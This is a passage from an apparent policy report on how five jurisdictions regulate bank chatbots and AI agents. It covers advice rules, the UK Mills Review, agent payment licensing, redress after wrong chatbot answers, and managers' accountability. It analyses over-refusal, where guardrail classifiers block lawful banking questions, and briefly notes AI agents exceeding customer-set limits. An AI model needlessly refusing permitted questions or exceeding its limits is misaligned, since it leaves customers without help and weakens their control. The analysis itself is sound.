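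South Korea's Financial Consumer Protection Act covers deposits, loans, investments and insurance in one law. A firm that recommends an investment or a loan to an ordinary customer must first find out about the customer's finances and purpose, and must not recommend anything unsuitable. It must also explain the product. If the customer asks for a riskier investment that the firm has not recommended, the firm must check whether it is appropriate and warn the customer if it is not.

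In September 2021 the Korean FSC decided that several finance apps that compared and suggested products were acting as intermediaries. This surprised the companies, which had regarded the service as advertising, and Kakao Pay and others had to suspend or redesign services within weeks. A supervisor can evidently make large changes to which services it regulates just by interpreting existing rules, with little notice to companies or their users.

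Singapore's Financial Advisers Act can cover anyone in the business of advising others about investment products, including through publications, subject to exemptions. Its main duty is narrower and applies when a licensed adviser makes a recommendation to a person who can reasonably be expected to rely on it. The adviser must have a reasonable basis for the recommendation, which means considering the person's aims, finances and needs. This reliance test suits chatbots because customers may well rely on a confidently worded answer even if the bank labels it as general information.

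The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has had guidelines since October 2018 for digital services that use algorithms to give investment advice with little or no human involvement. It expects firms to test the algorithm and to have staff who understand it. MAS may let a fully automated service collect less information about a customer's finances if it offers a narrow range of simple products and uses screening questions to turn away unsuitable people. MAS wrote this for questionnaires with fixed options. Customers who can type freely to a language model may reveal far more than a questionnaire asks, which makes it harder to argue that the service had no reason to consider that information.

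For products other than investments, the same sentence can be regulated in one country and not in another. "You should move your loan to us" is a recommendation under the Korean Act. Since 20 November 2026, EU member states have also had to apply the credit advice rules in a new consumer credit directive. In the UK, advising someone how to clear a debt owed to another lender requires a separate permission for debt counselling. Singapore's Financial Advisers Act does not cover ordinary loans, and American federal law has no general suitability rule for them.

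### How a conversation turns into advice

Firms rarely intend their customer-service chatbots to give investment advice. The trouble usually starts with a follow-up question.

Suppose a customer first asks how a bank's three funds differ. The chatbot describes each fund's charges and risks, which is information. The customer then writes, "I'm 41 and won't touch this for ten years. Which one?" A language model bases its reply on the whole conversation, including the customer's age and ten-year horizon. It could easily answer, "With ten years to invest, the Growth Fund would usually be the better fit." This names a particular product and draws on the customer's circumstances, so it meets the EU's definition of a personal recommendation. The word "usually" does not change that, and neither would a notice that the chatbot does not give advice, if a reasonable customer would still read the sentence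 as a recommendation.

An exchange with a chatbot can amount to regulated advice even if no single sentence looks suspicious. "The Growth Fund suits longer periods" is ordinary product information on a web page, but it can become advice once a customer has said how long they plan to invest. A guardrail therefore has to check the earlier messages as well as the draft reply. When a customer is logged in, the prompt may also contain their account balance and recent transactions, so the chatbot can personalise its answer even to a general question.

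Under the FCA's perimeter guidance, a firm can use factual questions to narrow a list of products without giving advice, depending on how it presents the process and the result. The firm can check this presentation before launch if the tool is scripted, but not if a language model generates the replies.

The FCA has had trouble before with using conversation as a trigger for the duty to advise. From 2014, its mortgage rules generally required lenders to give advice if a sale involved interactive dialogue, such as a telephone call, because customers might think they were receiving advice anyway. Lenders responded by avoiding useful conversations, and the FCA removed the trigger in July 2025. Lenders must still advise customers who need or ask for advice, but a conversation no longer automatically creates that duty.

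Firms have several ways to keep a chatbot from giving regulated advice. The cheapest is to tell the model in its standing instructions not to recommend products, but a model can fail to follow an instruction, particularly late in a long conversation. A firm can also train a separate classifier to detect requests for a recommendation and send them to an adviser, or remove personal data from the prompt whenever the topic is investments. The strictest option is to use the language model only to work out what the customer wants, and then display text that staff have approved. Woori Bank's division of work between fixed procedures and a generative model, described earlier, resembles this last approach.

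Each method turns away some customers who wanted only information. Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask a chatbot about savings and investments, and 500 of them want a personal recommendation. A classifier that catches 95% of those requests and wrongly stops 5% of the rest would block 475 requests for advice and miss 25. It would also block 475 of the 9,500 ordinary questions, so half the people it turned away would have asked something the bank could lawfully answer. Real classifiers may do better or worse, but the KakaoBank and FinRAG researchers measured over-refusal on plain banking questions, which suggests the problem is not small.

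A firm has good reason to accept some unnecessary refusals. Failing to block a personal recommendation can lead to a complaint or a penalty, while a customer who is refused unnecessarily will probably just leave. That customer may then ask ChatGPT the same question. The firm has complied with the rules, but the customer may still get a personal recommendation, from a company with no duty to check that it is suitable.

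A firm can instead obtain the permissions needed for its chatbot to give advice. It could use the language model for the conversation and a fixed program, which it can test exhaustively, to apply the suitability rules and pick the product. The model would still have to record the customer's answers correctly and describe the recommendation without changing it. This looks like the most promising design for reply four, but it costs much more than a help-desk chatbot because the firm takes on every duty of an adviser.

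### General-purpose chatbots and the Mills Review

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the regulatory perimeter in all five jurisdictions, for slightly different reasons. MiFID II applies to companies that provide investment services as a regular business. ESMA warned in March 2025 that publicly available AI tools are not authorised or supervised and need not act in investors' interest. In the United States, the Advisers Act excludes genuine publications of general circulation, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that did not tailor advice to individual readers. A chatbot that answers one person's question about their own savings fits the exclusion poorly. Its provider could more plausibly argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising on securities.

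The UK has examined the question most closely. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then an FCA executive director, to consider how AI would change retail finance by 2030. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), draws on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. It concludes that the existing regulatory framework is sound but that AI is already straining the boundary between regulated and unregulated activities.

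Under British law, a company needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product, by way of business. The technology is irrelevant, so a bank that advises through a chatbot faces the same test as one that advises in a branch. Mills sees this as a strength. But a general-purpose chatbot can influence a decision much as a bank's advice does without clearly carrying on any specified activity. In the review's research, about 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, while roughly 9% use traditional advice. Few know that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

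Licensed firms told the Mills review that the rules stop them from giving the personalised help that unlicensed platforms offer freely. Mills also notes that the platforms' business models are changing, and that a chatbot provider that charges for referrals, or for a product's position in an answer, starts to resemble a broker, possibly before any supervisor has noticed.

Mills therefore first recommends that the FCA review the scale and effect of general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter, within three to six months of the July report. The review would examine how people use these chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the legal tests for advice, promotion and "by way of business" apply to a conversation. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, asking the government to change the perimeter, and making no change. It cannot change the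 perimeter itself, because the Treasury defines it in legislation.

For the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking for stronger powers. One option is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a particular activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who does it to get a full licence. Another is direct enforcement under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, the general consumer law that the competition authority now enforces.

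The FCA's response has been cautious. According to EconoTimes, it said in October 2026 that it would fold six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work and test how firms use AI, and it urged AI providers to be clearer about the limits of their answers. Three days later its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). That position is compatible with the first recommendation, since Mills thinks guidance alone could provide early clarity. It fits less well with the proposal to seek new powers, which would need the government and, in some cases, Parliament to act. Six months from the review's publication is 6 January 2027.

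The case for extending the perimeter is that chatbots can influence customers' decisions without their providers bearing the responsibility that licensed advisers do. If two customers receive the same recommendation and lose the same amount, it seems arbitrary that a suitability rule protected only one of them. Licensed firms also want equal treatment. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, called for a level playing field in comments reported in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. PIMFA's members compete with chatbots, so the argument is partly self-interested, but it may still be valid.

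Opponents of extension can argue that it could hurt people who have no adviser. If every personalised answer about money needed a licence, chatbot providers would probably block such questions instead of assessing suitability for millions of users. People whose banks will not help them would then face the same over-refusal from other chatbots that already affects banks' chatbots. The simulation research described earlier, in which chatbots' advice broadly matched economists' theory, suggests that losing this advice could do substantial harm. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk doubts that the advice is so beneficial. International Adviser quotes him as saying that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone will not close the advice gap, because good advice depends on understanding the client.

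Complaint numbers cannot settle whether general-purpose chatbots are harming people, because a person harmed by one usually cannot take the provider to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA would have to look for the harm directly, for example by asking people what they did after consulting a chatbot and what it cost them. Mills's review would be a sensible place to do that.

Much of the disagreement is about what a licence would change. It would give someone a reason to check whether an answer suits the customer and would restrict payments that bias the answer, but it would not directly make the model more accurate. Restricting those payments does not require a full licence. A rule against undisclosed paid placement in answers about financial products, perhaps through the Designated Activities Regime, would address the risk that accuracy tests are least likely to catch and leave free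 help available. Suitability duties for every conversation would be much harder to justify on present evidence.

Mills also suggests that, if models become more reliable, the FCA could adjust targeted support to let licensed firms give more individual help through AI. That would narrow the gap between what a bank's chatbot and a general-purpose one can say, without bringing any technology company inside the perimeter.

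### When the chatbot acts

The argument that general-purpose chatbots fall outside financial regulation is much weaker once the chatbot moves money or buys a fund for a customer, because those are regulated activities and discussing them often is not.

The FCA's web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer agents. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products will need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they develop. The activities that may require it include payment services, credit broking, financial promotions and advice. Calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation. The FCA admits that the legal questions can be difficult,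 especially where a language model relies on personalised context, and says that it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without permission.

*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That is a useful rule of thumb for developers, but the law is stricter, since the fourth reply is regulated advice even if customers make the purchase themselves.

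The page also covers the reverse case, where a customer sends an agent to the bank. Software that identifies itself as the 41-year-old's agent might instruct the imaginary bank to pay £9,000. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA leaves firms to decide whether to accept such payments at all. Refusing them may protect customers from fraud, but it could also help a bank keep out an agent that would move their savings to a better account elsewhere. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology companies but has not set a date.

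On 30 November the FCA followed this with examples of good and poor practice. According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), its main message was that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

South Korea has taken a more prescriptive approach. On 1 December 2026 the FSC announced a plan to change the law for AI agents that make transfers and take out financial products, and to test them first in a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes certain rules for a controlled trial. ZDNet Korea reports that the trial will have two stages. In the first, agents may move money between a customer's own accounts and change payment dates. In the second, they may send money to other people and sign customers up for low-risk financial products. The first stage starts in January 2027, according to 김 (2026), in *'AI가 대신 이체' 내년 1월 실증…금융위, '지급지시업' 신설 추진*.

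The newspaper Edaily illustrates the idea with an office worker who asks an assistant whether there is enough money to cover this month's card bill. The assistant compares the account balance with the amount due, suggests a transfer from another account with money to spare, and makes the transfer after the worker approves. The order of the stages makes sense because a mistaken transfer between a customer's own accounts is easy to reverse, whereas money sent to a stranger may be impossible to recover.

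Korean banks already offer something close to this in their own apps. A new KakaoBank feature looks at the last three months of transfers and suggests a regular payment, such as rent (이데일리, *매달 보내던 월세, AI가 먼저 권한다"…금융권, AI 결제 공동 실증도*, 2026). The customer checks the payee and amount, then authenticates the payment.

Companies that are not banks raise a harder legal question. Korea's FSC wants to create a licence for "payment instruction", held by businesses that tell a bank to move a customer's money but never hold or settle it. The EU and the UK have licensed a similar activity, payment initiation, since 2018. Korea had no equivalent for agents, and ZDNet Korea notes that a 2020 draft law would have set the minimum capital for the new licence at only 150 million won. At that level, small companies could enter, which is good for competition but leaves less money to pay for mistakes. The government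 aims to introduce the bill in the first half of 2027.

Each agent would carry a digital token recording what the customer has authorised it to do, under what conditions and up to what limit. The customer would also have to approve every transaction before it takes effect. This approval requirement is stricter than the longer-term arrangement Mills has in mind, in which the agent acts within limits that the customer sets in advance and can revoke. Approving each transaction gives customers a chance to catch a wrong payee. It probably protects them less when they buy a financial product, because they can quickly check a name and an amount but cannot judge from a confirmation screen whether a fund suits them.

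For products, the sales rules therefore matter more than the approval button. iNews24 reports that the FSC plans a code of conduct applying the sales principles of the Financial Consumer Protection Act to AI services, because lawmakers wrote the current rules for human conduct. The FSC also intends to clarify which type of licence each AI service needs. Until then, it is unclear how an agent would carry out the duty to explain a product, or whether an explanation would count if the customer's own agent read it.

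Liability for an agent's mistakes is also unsettled, and the FSC says it will work out the rules in stages. Financial companies welcome the trial but worry about how long the common payment standards will take, according to Financial News. A public-private task force starts work this month on the standards, the code of conduct and AI risk management, so the first trials may begin before the rules governing them are ready.

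## What a customer can claim after a wrong answer

A customer of the imaginary bank signed a five-year fixed-rate loan in June 2023. In March 2026 the customer asks the chatbot whether early repayment is free, and it replies, "You can repay at any time and there is no charge." That is true only for loans signed since January 2024. The customer repays the remaining £9,000 out of savings, and the bank takes the 1% charge set out in the contract. The customer wants the £90 back.

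In all five jurisdictions, the bank would struggle to deny that the chatbot's answer was its own. Its better argument is that the answer did no harm. The customer owed the charge whatever the chatbot said, and repaying 27 months early saved about £750 in interest at a rate of 7%. After the charge and roughly £100 of lost savings interest, the customer was still more than £500 better off.

The claim therefore depends on how the law measures loss. One method puts customers where they would have been if the bank had answered correctly. This customer would then get nothing, unless the £9,000 had a better use, such as clearing a credit card. The other method puts customers where they would have been if the bank's answer had been true, which here is worth £90. Courts usually apply the first method to careless statements and the second to broken promises, while ombudsmen and mediators have more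 freedom.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a discount on flights. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, issued the ruling.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada eventually admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it would update the chatbot, but refused the refund.

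Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, inferred that the airline was treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

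Rivers then applied the Canadian test for negligent misrepresentation and found for Moffatt on all five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, since nothing told a customer which part of the website to believe.
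5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Rivers said little about why the airline had been careless. Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not discuss how it was built or tested. A bank that could show careful testing would have an argument that Air Canada did not make. The airline also said that its contract terms protected it, but it did not file them, so the tribunal did not decide the point.

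The award was C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The two tickets listed in the ruling add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be C$10 too low because of an arithmetic error. In effect, Moffatt received the discount that the chatbot had promised. The award also fits the first measure of loss, since a customer who knew the rule could have claimed the discount before flying. In the loan customer's case, a correct answer would not have removed the £90 charge.

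### How far the ruling reaches

The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court, even in British Columbia. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic mailing list, called the Moffatt ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of Canadian law, which had previously dealt with tools that followed a fixed program. Lawyers elsewhere use it mostly as an illustration. Business Law Today acknowledges that it is not a court decision but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools, and Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, still used it as their starting point for South Africa in October 2026. Its reasoning should apply fairly well in England,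 Singapore and most American states, whose courts use similar tests for careless statements.

A Dutch ruling is more useful for banks. On 30 March, Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, decided a case about the online bank bunq. A customer living in Spain wanted to stop a dubious company from collecting a direct debit. The bank's chatbot suggested blocking the company or moving her balance to her savings account, and she moved the money. The savings account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and she reached that limit in May, June and July 2025. She could not access all her money for more than two months and claimed €8,159.66.

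The bank defended the advice as suitable and did not deny responsibility for what the chatbot said. The committee decided the case on the chat log, which showed that the chatbot had told the customer, immediately after suggesting the transfer, that she had two withdrawals left that month. It held that she had not proved the advice wrong or incomplete, and rejected her claim for damages. It also held that using a chatbot to talk to customers is not automated decision-making under EU data protection law, because the customer herself had decided to move the money.

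A transcript can also help the customer. In a case before CIFO, the financial ombudsman for the Channel Islands, a borrower said her lender had agreed to early repayment without a charge. Nobody had recorded the calls, so she could not prove it, and CIFO thought she should pay the £1,153 early-repayment penalty. A loan customer who used a chatbot is in a better position if the transcript survives. Taking a screenshot, as Moffatt did, is sensible because an app may hide old messages once a loan is closed.

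### The £90 claim in five jurisdictions

No published decision in the five jurisdictions matches the loan case exactly, so the last column is an estimate.

| | Main legal ground | What the customer must prove | Where to go if the bank refuses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National contract law; ban on misleading practices | The wrong answer and a loss | National dispute scheme, such as Kifid | Refund only if the customer shows a loss |
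| UK | What is fair and reasonable, including the Consumer Duty | Enough to persuade an ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service | Charge stands, with a modest payment for distress |
| US | State consumer law; negligent misrepresentation | The wrong answer, reliance and a loss | Small claims court or arbitration | Refund as a gesture of goodwill |
| South Korea | Duty to explain | The wrong explanation and a loss; the bank must disprove fault | Financial Supervisory Service | Full or partial refund through mediation |
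| Singapore | Negligent misstatement; contract | The wrong answer, reliance and a loss | Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre | Settlement in mediation |

The UK has the best evidence, because the Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions and has dealt with the same mistake by human staff. In *DRN-5712446*, Zopa Bank wrongly told a borrower by telephone that early repayment carried no penalty. He had signed the loan agreement 51 minutes earlier, and both the agreement and an email from Zopa gave the correct information. An investigator proposed halving the charge, but the ombudsman, who has the final say, left it in place and awarded £175 for distress and inconvenience. She saw no reason for the remedy to treat the wrong information as true.

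A written mistake also brought customers little compensation in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5106745*. A mortgage lender told the borrowers in an online message that they could repay without a charge a year before they actually could, and they sold the property. They received £100. Staff had given them the correct date by telephone nine days before the message, and a later statement also showed the charge. The ombudsman thought the borrowers should have checked.

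The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision in *DRN-4800515* depended on what the customers would have done if they had been given the right figure. Barclays told a couple by phone that repaying their mortgage would cost £600, then charged them more than £6,000. The ombudsman approved the bank's offer to refund half the charge and pay £350, but refused a full refund. Barclays had emailed the correct information on the day of the call, and the couple probably could not have waited for the charge to lapse because the buyer of the flat was setting the completion date.

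In Moffatt, Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another, but in these decisions the British ombudsmen expected customers to notice that the documents disagreed. In the UK, the claim would be weak if the bank's repayment screen showed the £90 before the customer confirmed, and much stronger if the bank took the money afterwards without showing the charge. Even if the customer lost the argument about the charge, a £100 payment for distress would more than cover it.

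The Consumer Duty strengthens the complaint, because the ombudsman takes it into account in deciding what is fair, but the customer cannot sue for a breach of it. In court, the customer's best argument may be section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015. It makes what a trader tells a consumer about its service part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account in a later decision about the service. Deciding to repay the loan seems to be such a decision, although the bank might dispute that a loan is a service in this sense. A court that accepted the argument could hold the bank to what it told the customer, but none of the three decisions discusses the section.

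The ombudsman is free for the customer, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. Its compensation limit of £455,000 matters more for a bad answer about a pension (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Understanding compensation for financial loss*). A rule change on 1 October 2026 confirmed that an ombudsman applies the standards in force when the firm acted (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Modernising the Redress System*, 2026). An ombudsman would therefore not compare the bank's answer in March with the good-practice examples that the FCA published in October.

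Complaints about firms' use of AI are still rare, but the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) asked the FCA, in its February response to the Mills Review, to set expectations for how firms explain AI's part in an outcome, what records they keep, and what happens when a customer's agent deals directly with a bank's chatbot. The service also estimated, from an early, small sample, that AI had helped write up to 35% of customers' replies to its first assessments. AI made some replies clearer, but others cited laws that do not exist.

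In the EU, the customer relies mainly on national contract law. If a German borrower shows that the bank broke a duty, the bank must prove that it was not at fault. EU law also bans misleading commercial practices, including those that affect how a consumer uses a contractual right, and requires member states to give harmed consumers a remedy. In a joint statement, *AP and ACM* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the Dutch data protection and consumer authorities told companies to make sure their chatbots do not give incorrect, evasive or misleading information. The customer still has to show harm, and Kifid's approach to proof suggests that it would examine the claimed loss closely.

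The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output, which might have helped a customer who could not tell why a chatbot went wrong. It would not have helped the loan customer, who already has the wrong answer on screen and whose claim is missing only a loss.

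The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. According to its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability. The directive therefore does not cover a wrong answer that costs a customer £90, or an entire pension, unless the customer also suffers one of the listed harms.

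In the United States, a chatbot's false statement about a charge could break the federal ban on deceptive practices, even if the bank did not intend to deceive. Kiplinger's *AI ChatBots Create Risks, Frustration for Bank Customers, Report Says* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report that warned banks they could break the law if they implemented chatbots poorly. But only public authorities can enforce the Dodd-Frank version of the ban, and the bureau passes individual complaints on to the firm without ruling on them. The customer would have to sue under state law, and some states' consumer statutes exempt banks.

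The contract may also rule out an ordinary lawsuit. Many American financial contracts require customers to settle disputes through arbitration, a private alternative to court, and bar them from joining class actions. The Supreme Court upheld these class-action bans in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), and in 2017 Congress overturned a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that would have limited them. One persistent customer will probably still get a refund, because the bank's arbitration fees would exceed the charge. But if the chatbot gave the same answer to 50,000 borrowers, the bank would have collected £4.5 million, and most borrowers would never claim a refund. A public authority would have to act to recover that money.

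South Korea's Financial Consumer Protection Act places the lightest burden of proof on customers. A firm must explain a loan's important terms, including any early-repayment charge, when it recommends the loan or when an ordinary customer asks. If it explains them wrongly and the customer loses money, the firm must pay unless it proves that the error was neither deliberate nor negligent. The customer must still prove the wrong explanation and the loss, and the duty may not cover questions about a loan the customer already has. The Act also generally bars the charge after three years, so this customer could have repaid without it from June 2026, although the three extra months of interest would have come to more than £90.

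The customer can take the dispute to the Financial Supervisory Service, whose committee proposes a settlement. If both sides accept, it has the force of a court settlement. Seoul Shinmun's *은행권 흔드는 금융비서의 ‘입’* (2026) reported in August that, as banks expanded their AI assistants, concern was growing that they could not easily avoid responsibility for a wrong product recommendation or loan limit. The authorities were stressing the duty to explain, while the banks were deciding how much to leave to AI. The question was still open on 12 November, when Song Min-kyu of the Korea Institute of Finance called for clear responsibility for AI accidents, according to ETNews' *송민규 한국금융연구원 부원장 “금융 AI, 소비자 신뢰 확보해야”* (2026). The reversed burden of proof would matter a good deal here, because a bank would have to show what it had done to prevent the error.

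In Singapore, the customer would rely on contract or negligent misstatement, much as in England. The nearest local precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange breached its contract by reversing trades that its automated system had made at absurd prices. Because programs made the trades, the court assessed knowledge by looking at the programmers. That approach works for software that always gives the same output for the same input, but less well for a language model, because nobody wrote its answers.

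A £90 dispute would go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre (FIDReC). It tries mediation first, and an adjudicator can then make a decision that binds the firm if the customer accepts it. FIDReC does not review firms' pricing, so the complaint should be about being misled, not about the charge itself. Consumers have usually paid about S$50 for adjudication, roughly a third of the sum in dispute, which is a good reason to settle.

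### Whether "may contain errors" protects the firm

Many chatbots carry a notice that their answers may contain errors. A bank could use the notice as a term that excludes liability, or as evidence that the customer should not have relied on the answer.

A disclaimer is a weak way to exclude liability. EU and UK law do not enforce standard terms that are unfair to consumers, and the EU's list of suspect terms includes those that limit a seller's responsibility for commitments its agents make. Korean law invalidates terms that limit a company's liability for damages without good reason. US regulators do not accept that small print makes up for a misleading statement. Singapore law is more favourable to banks. Its courts have upheld clauses in which investors agreed that they had not relied on the bank's advice, although those cases mostly involved wealthy clients and large contracts.

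The notice is more useful as evidence about reliance. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act, what a trader says is subject to anything that qualified it on the same occasion, so a warning beside the answer might count. But a notice that appears under every reply does not help a customer tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A specific warning such as "This depends on when you signed your loan, so check your agreement" would protect the firm far better and also serve the customer better. In the British ombudsman's decisions, the lenders did well because they had given specific, correct information elsewhere, and general warnings played no part.

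On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking them. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court also reasoned that the summaries contained claims found in no source and that treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The order is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026), and Google has said that it will appeal (Xpert.Digital, *When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). The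 case was about reputation, so it is weaker authority for a customer who lost money.

### The same answer from a general-purpose chatbot

If the customer had asked ChatGPT and received the same wrong answer, the bank would have done nothing wrong, because its documents were correct and it said nothing misleading. The customer would owe the £90.

The customer's remaining option is a claim against the chatbot's provider. The Financial Ombudsman Service says that advice from unregulated AI platforms falls outside its remit, and the Korean and Singaporean schemes handle disputes with financial firms. Section 50 does not help either, because the chatbot was describing another firm's loan. An EU customer can use the rules on digital services, which cover some services that people get in exchange for personal data, but their main remedies are a repaired service, a lower price or an end to the contract.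 These do little for someone using a free chatbot, and compensation depends on national law.

The provider's terms are another obstacle. OpenAI's American terms have told users not to treat answers as their only source of truth, sent disputes to arbitration and capped liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. A European court might refuse to enforce parts of such terms, but few people would go to court over them. In its response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, the British charity Citizens Advice says that more and more people use and trust language models for financial advice, so this gap in protection affects a growing number of them. Extending an ombudsman's remit to personalised answers about financial products would close much of the gap without requiring chatbot providers to assess suitability, though the scheme would need funding.

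Customers are in a worse position when they use an outside AI agent. *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that under new Wells Fargo terms, which took effect on 24 November, the bank treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer if the customer gave it their login or permission to make transactions. This applies even if the agent misunderstood an instruction or exceeded its limits, except where consumer law requires otherwise. Citibank has adopted similar wording, while JPMorgan Chase has blocked agents that use customers' logins.

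The statutory exceptions may not cover much. American law limits a customer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Whether software counts as a person for this purpose is unsettled. A customer whose AI agent repays the wrong loan may currently have no claim against the bank and only a capped one against the developer. Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, argues that AI developers should bear direct responsibility for such accidents.

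## Who is responsible inside the firm and for bought-in models

If the imaginary bank's chatbot wrongly tells 50,000 borrowers that early repayment is free, the bank may have to compensate them and pay a fine, at its shareholders' expense. The people who launched the chatbot may lose nothing, because each can blame someone else. The technology team chose the model, for example, but the loans team supplied the documents. Supervisors try to prevent this by making firms decide in advance who is responsible for what.

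### Naming a person in the UK

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the people who run a financial firm need approval from the FCA or the PRA. Each has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they are in charge of. Banks, insurers and the largest other firms must also assign overall responsibility for each activity to a senior manager, and keep a map showing how the responsibilities fit together.

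A regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves three things:

1. The firm broke a rule.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The penalty can be a fine or a ban from the industry. A chatbot's wrong answer does not by itself meet the first condition, because a firm can make some mistakes and still comply with the Consumer Duty. Most disputes would probably be about the third condition.

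The regime has no specific responsibility for AI, so each firm decides who is responsible for its chatbot. At the imaginary bank, the chief operations officer might be responsible for the software and the head of retail banking for what customers are told. Each could assume that the other was checking for expired fee sheets. The authorities raised this problem in a 2022 discussion paper. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the options were to create a responsibility for AI, to add AI to existing managers' statements, or to explain how the duty to take reasonable steps applies to AI. Most respondents opposed a new responsibility, but many wanted practical guidance on reasonable steps.

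Under its general guidance on the test, the FCA considers what the manager knew or should have known, how they acted on it, and how well they supervised anyone they delegated the work to. A manager responsible for the loan chatbot would therefore want records of the test results they saw before launch, the error rate they accepted, who they put in charge of the documents, and what they did when complaints arrived. The law firm WilmerHale similarly recommends in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) that firms document their use of AI, test and monitor it, and record how they fixed any problems.

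The closest precedent comes from an IT failure at the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had outsourced the work to SABIS, a technology company in the same group, which relied on many subcontractors. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this arrangement adequately. SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but its confirmation was based partly on subcontractors' statements about work they still had to do.

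Abarca's case matters for chatbots because firms rely heavily on suppliers' assurances about AI. Wraight reports that in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contracts for AI they had bought. Abarca's fine suggests that a supplier's assurance will not protect a manager who had reason to check it and did not.

### Vouching for a model nobody can inspect

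Senior managers can object that they should not have to vouch for a model they cannot inspect. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which most providers keep secret, and even the provider's engineers cannot trace most answers to a cause. If nobody can explain why the chatbot invented a 10% repayment allowance, holding a bank executive responsible may seem unfair.

The law weakens this objection because it requires managers only to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee every answer. Managers are already responsible for call-centre staff whose minds they cannot inspect. They train the staff, listen to a sample of calls, and take anyone who keeps making mistakes off the phones. They can do much the same with a chatbot. The bank also controls most of what surrounds the model, including the documents, standing instructions, guardrails and the decision to switch the chatbot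 off.

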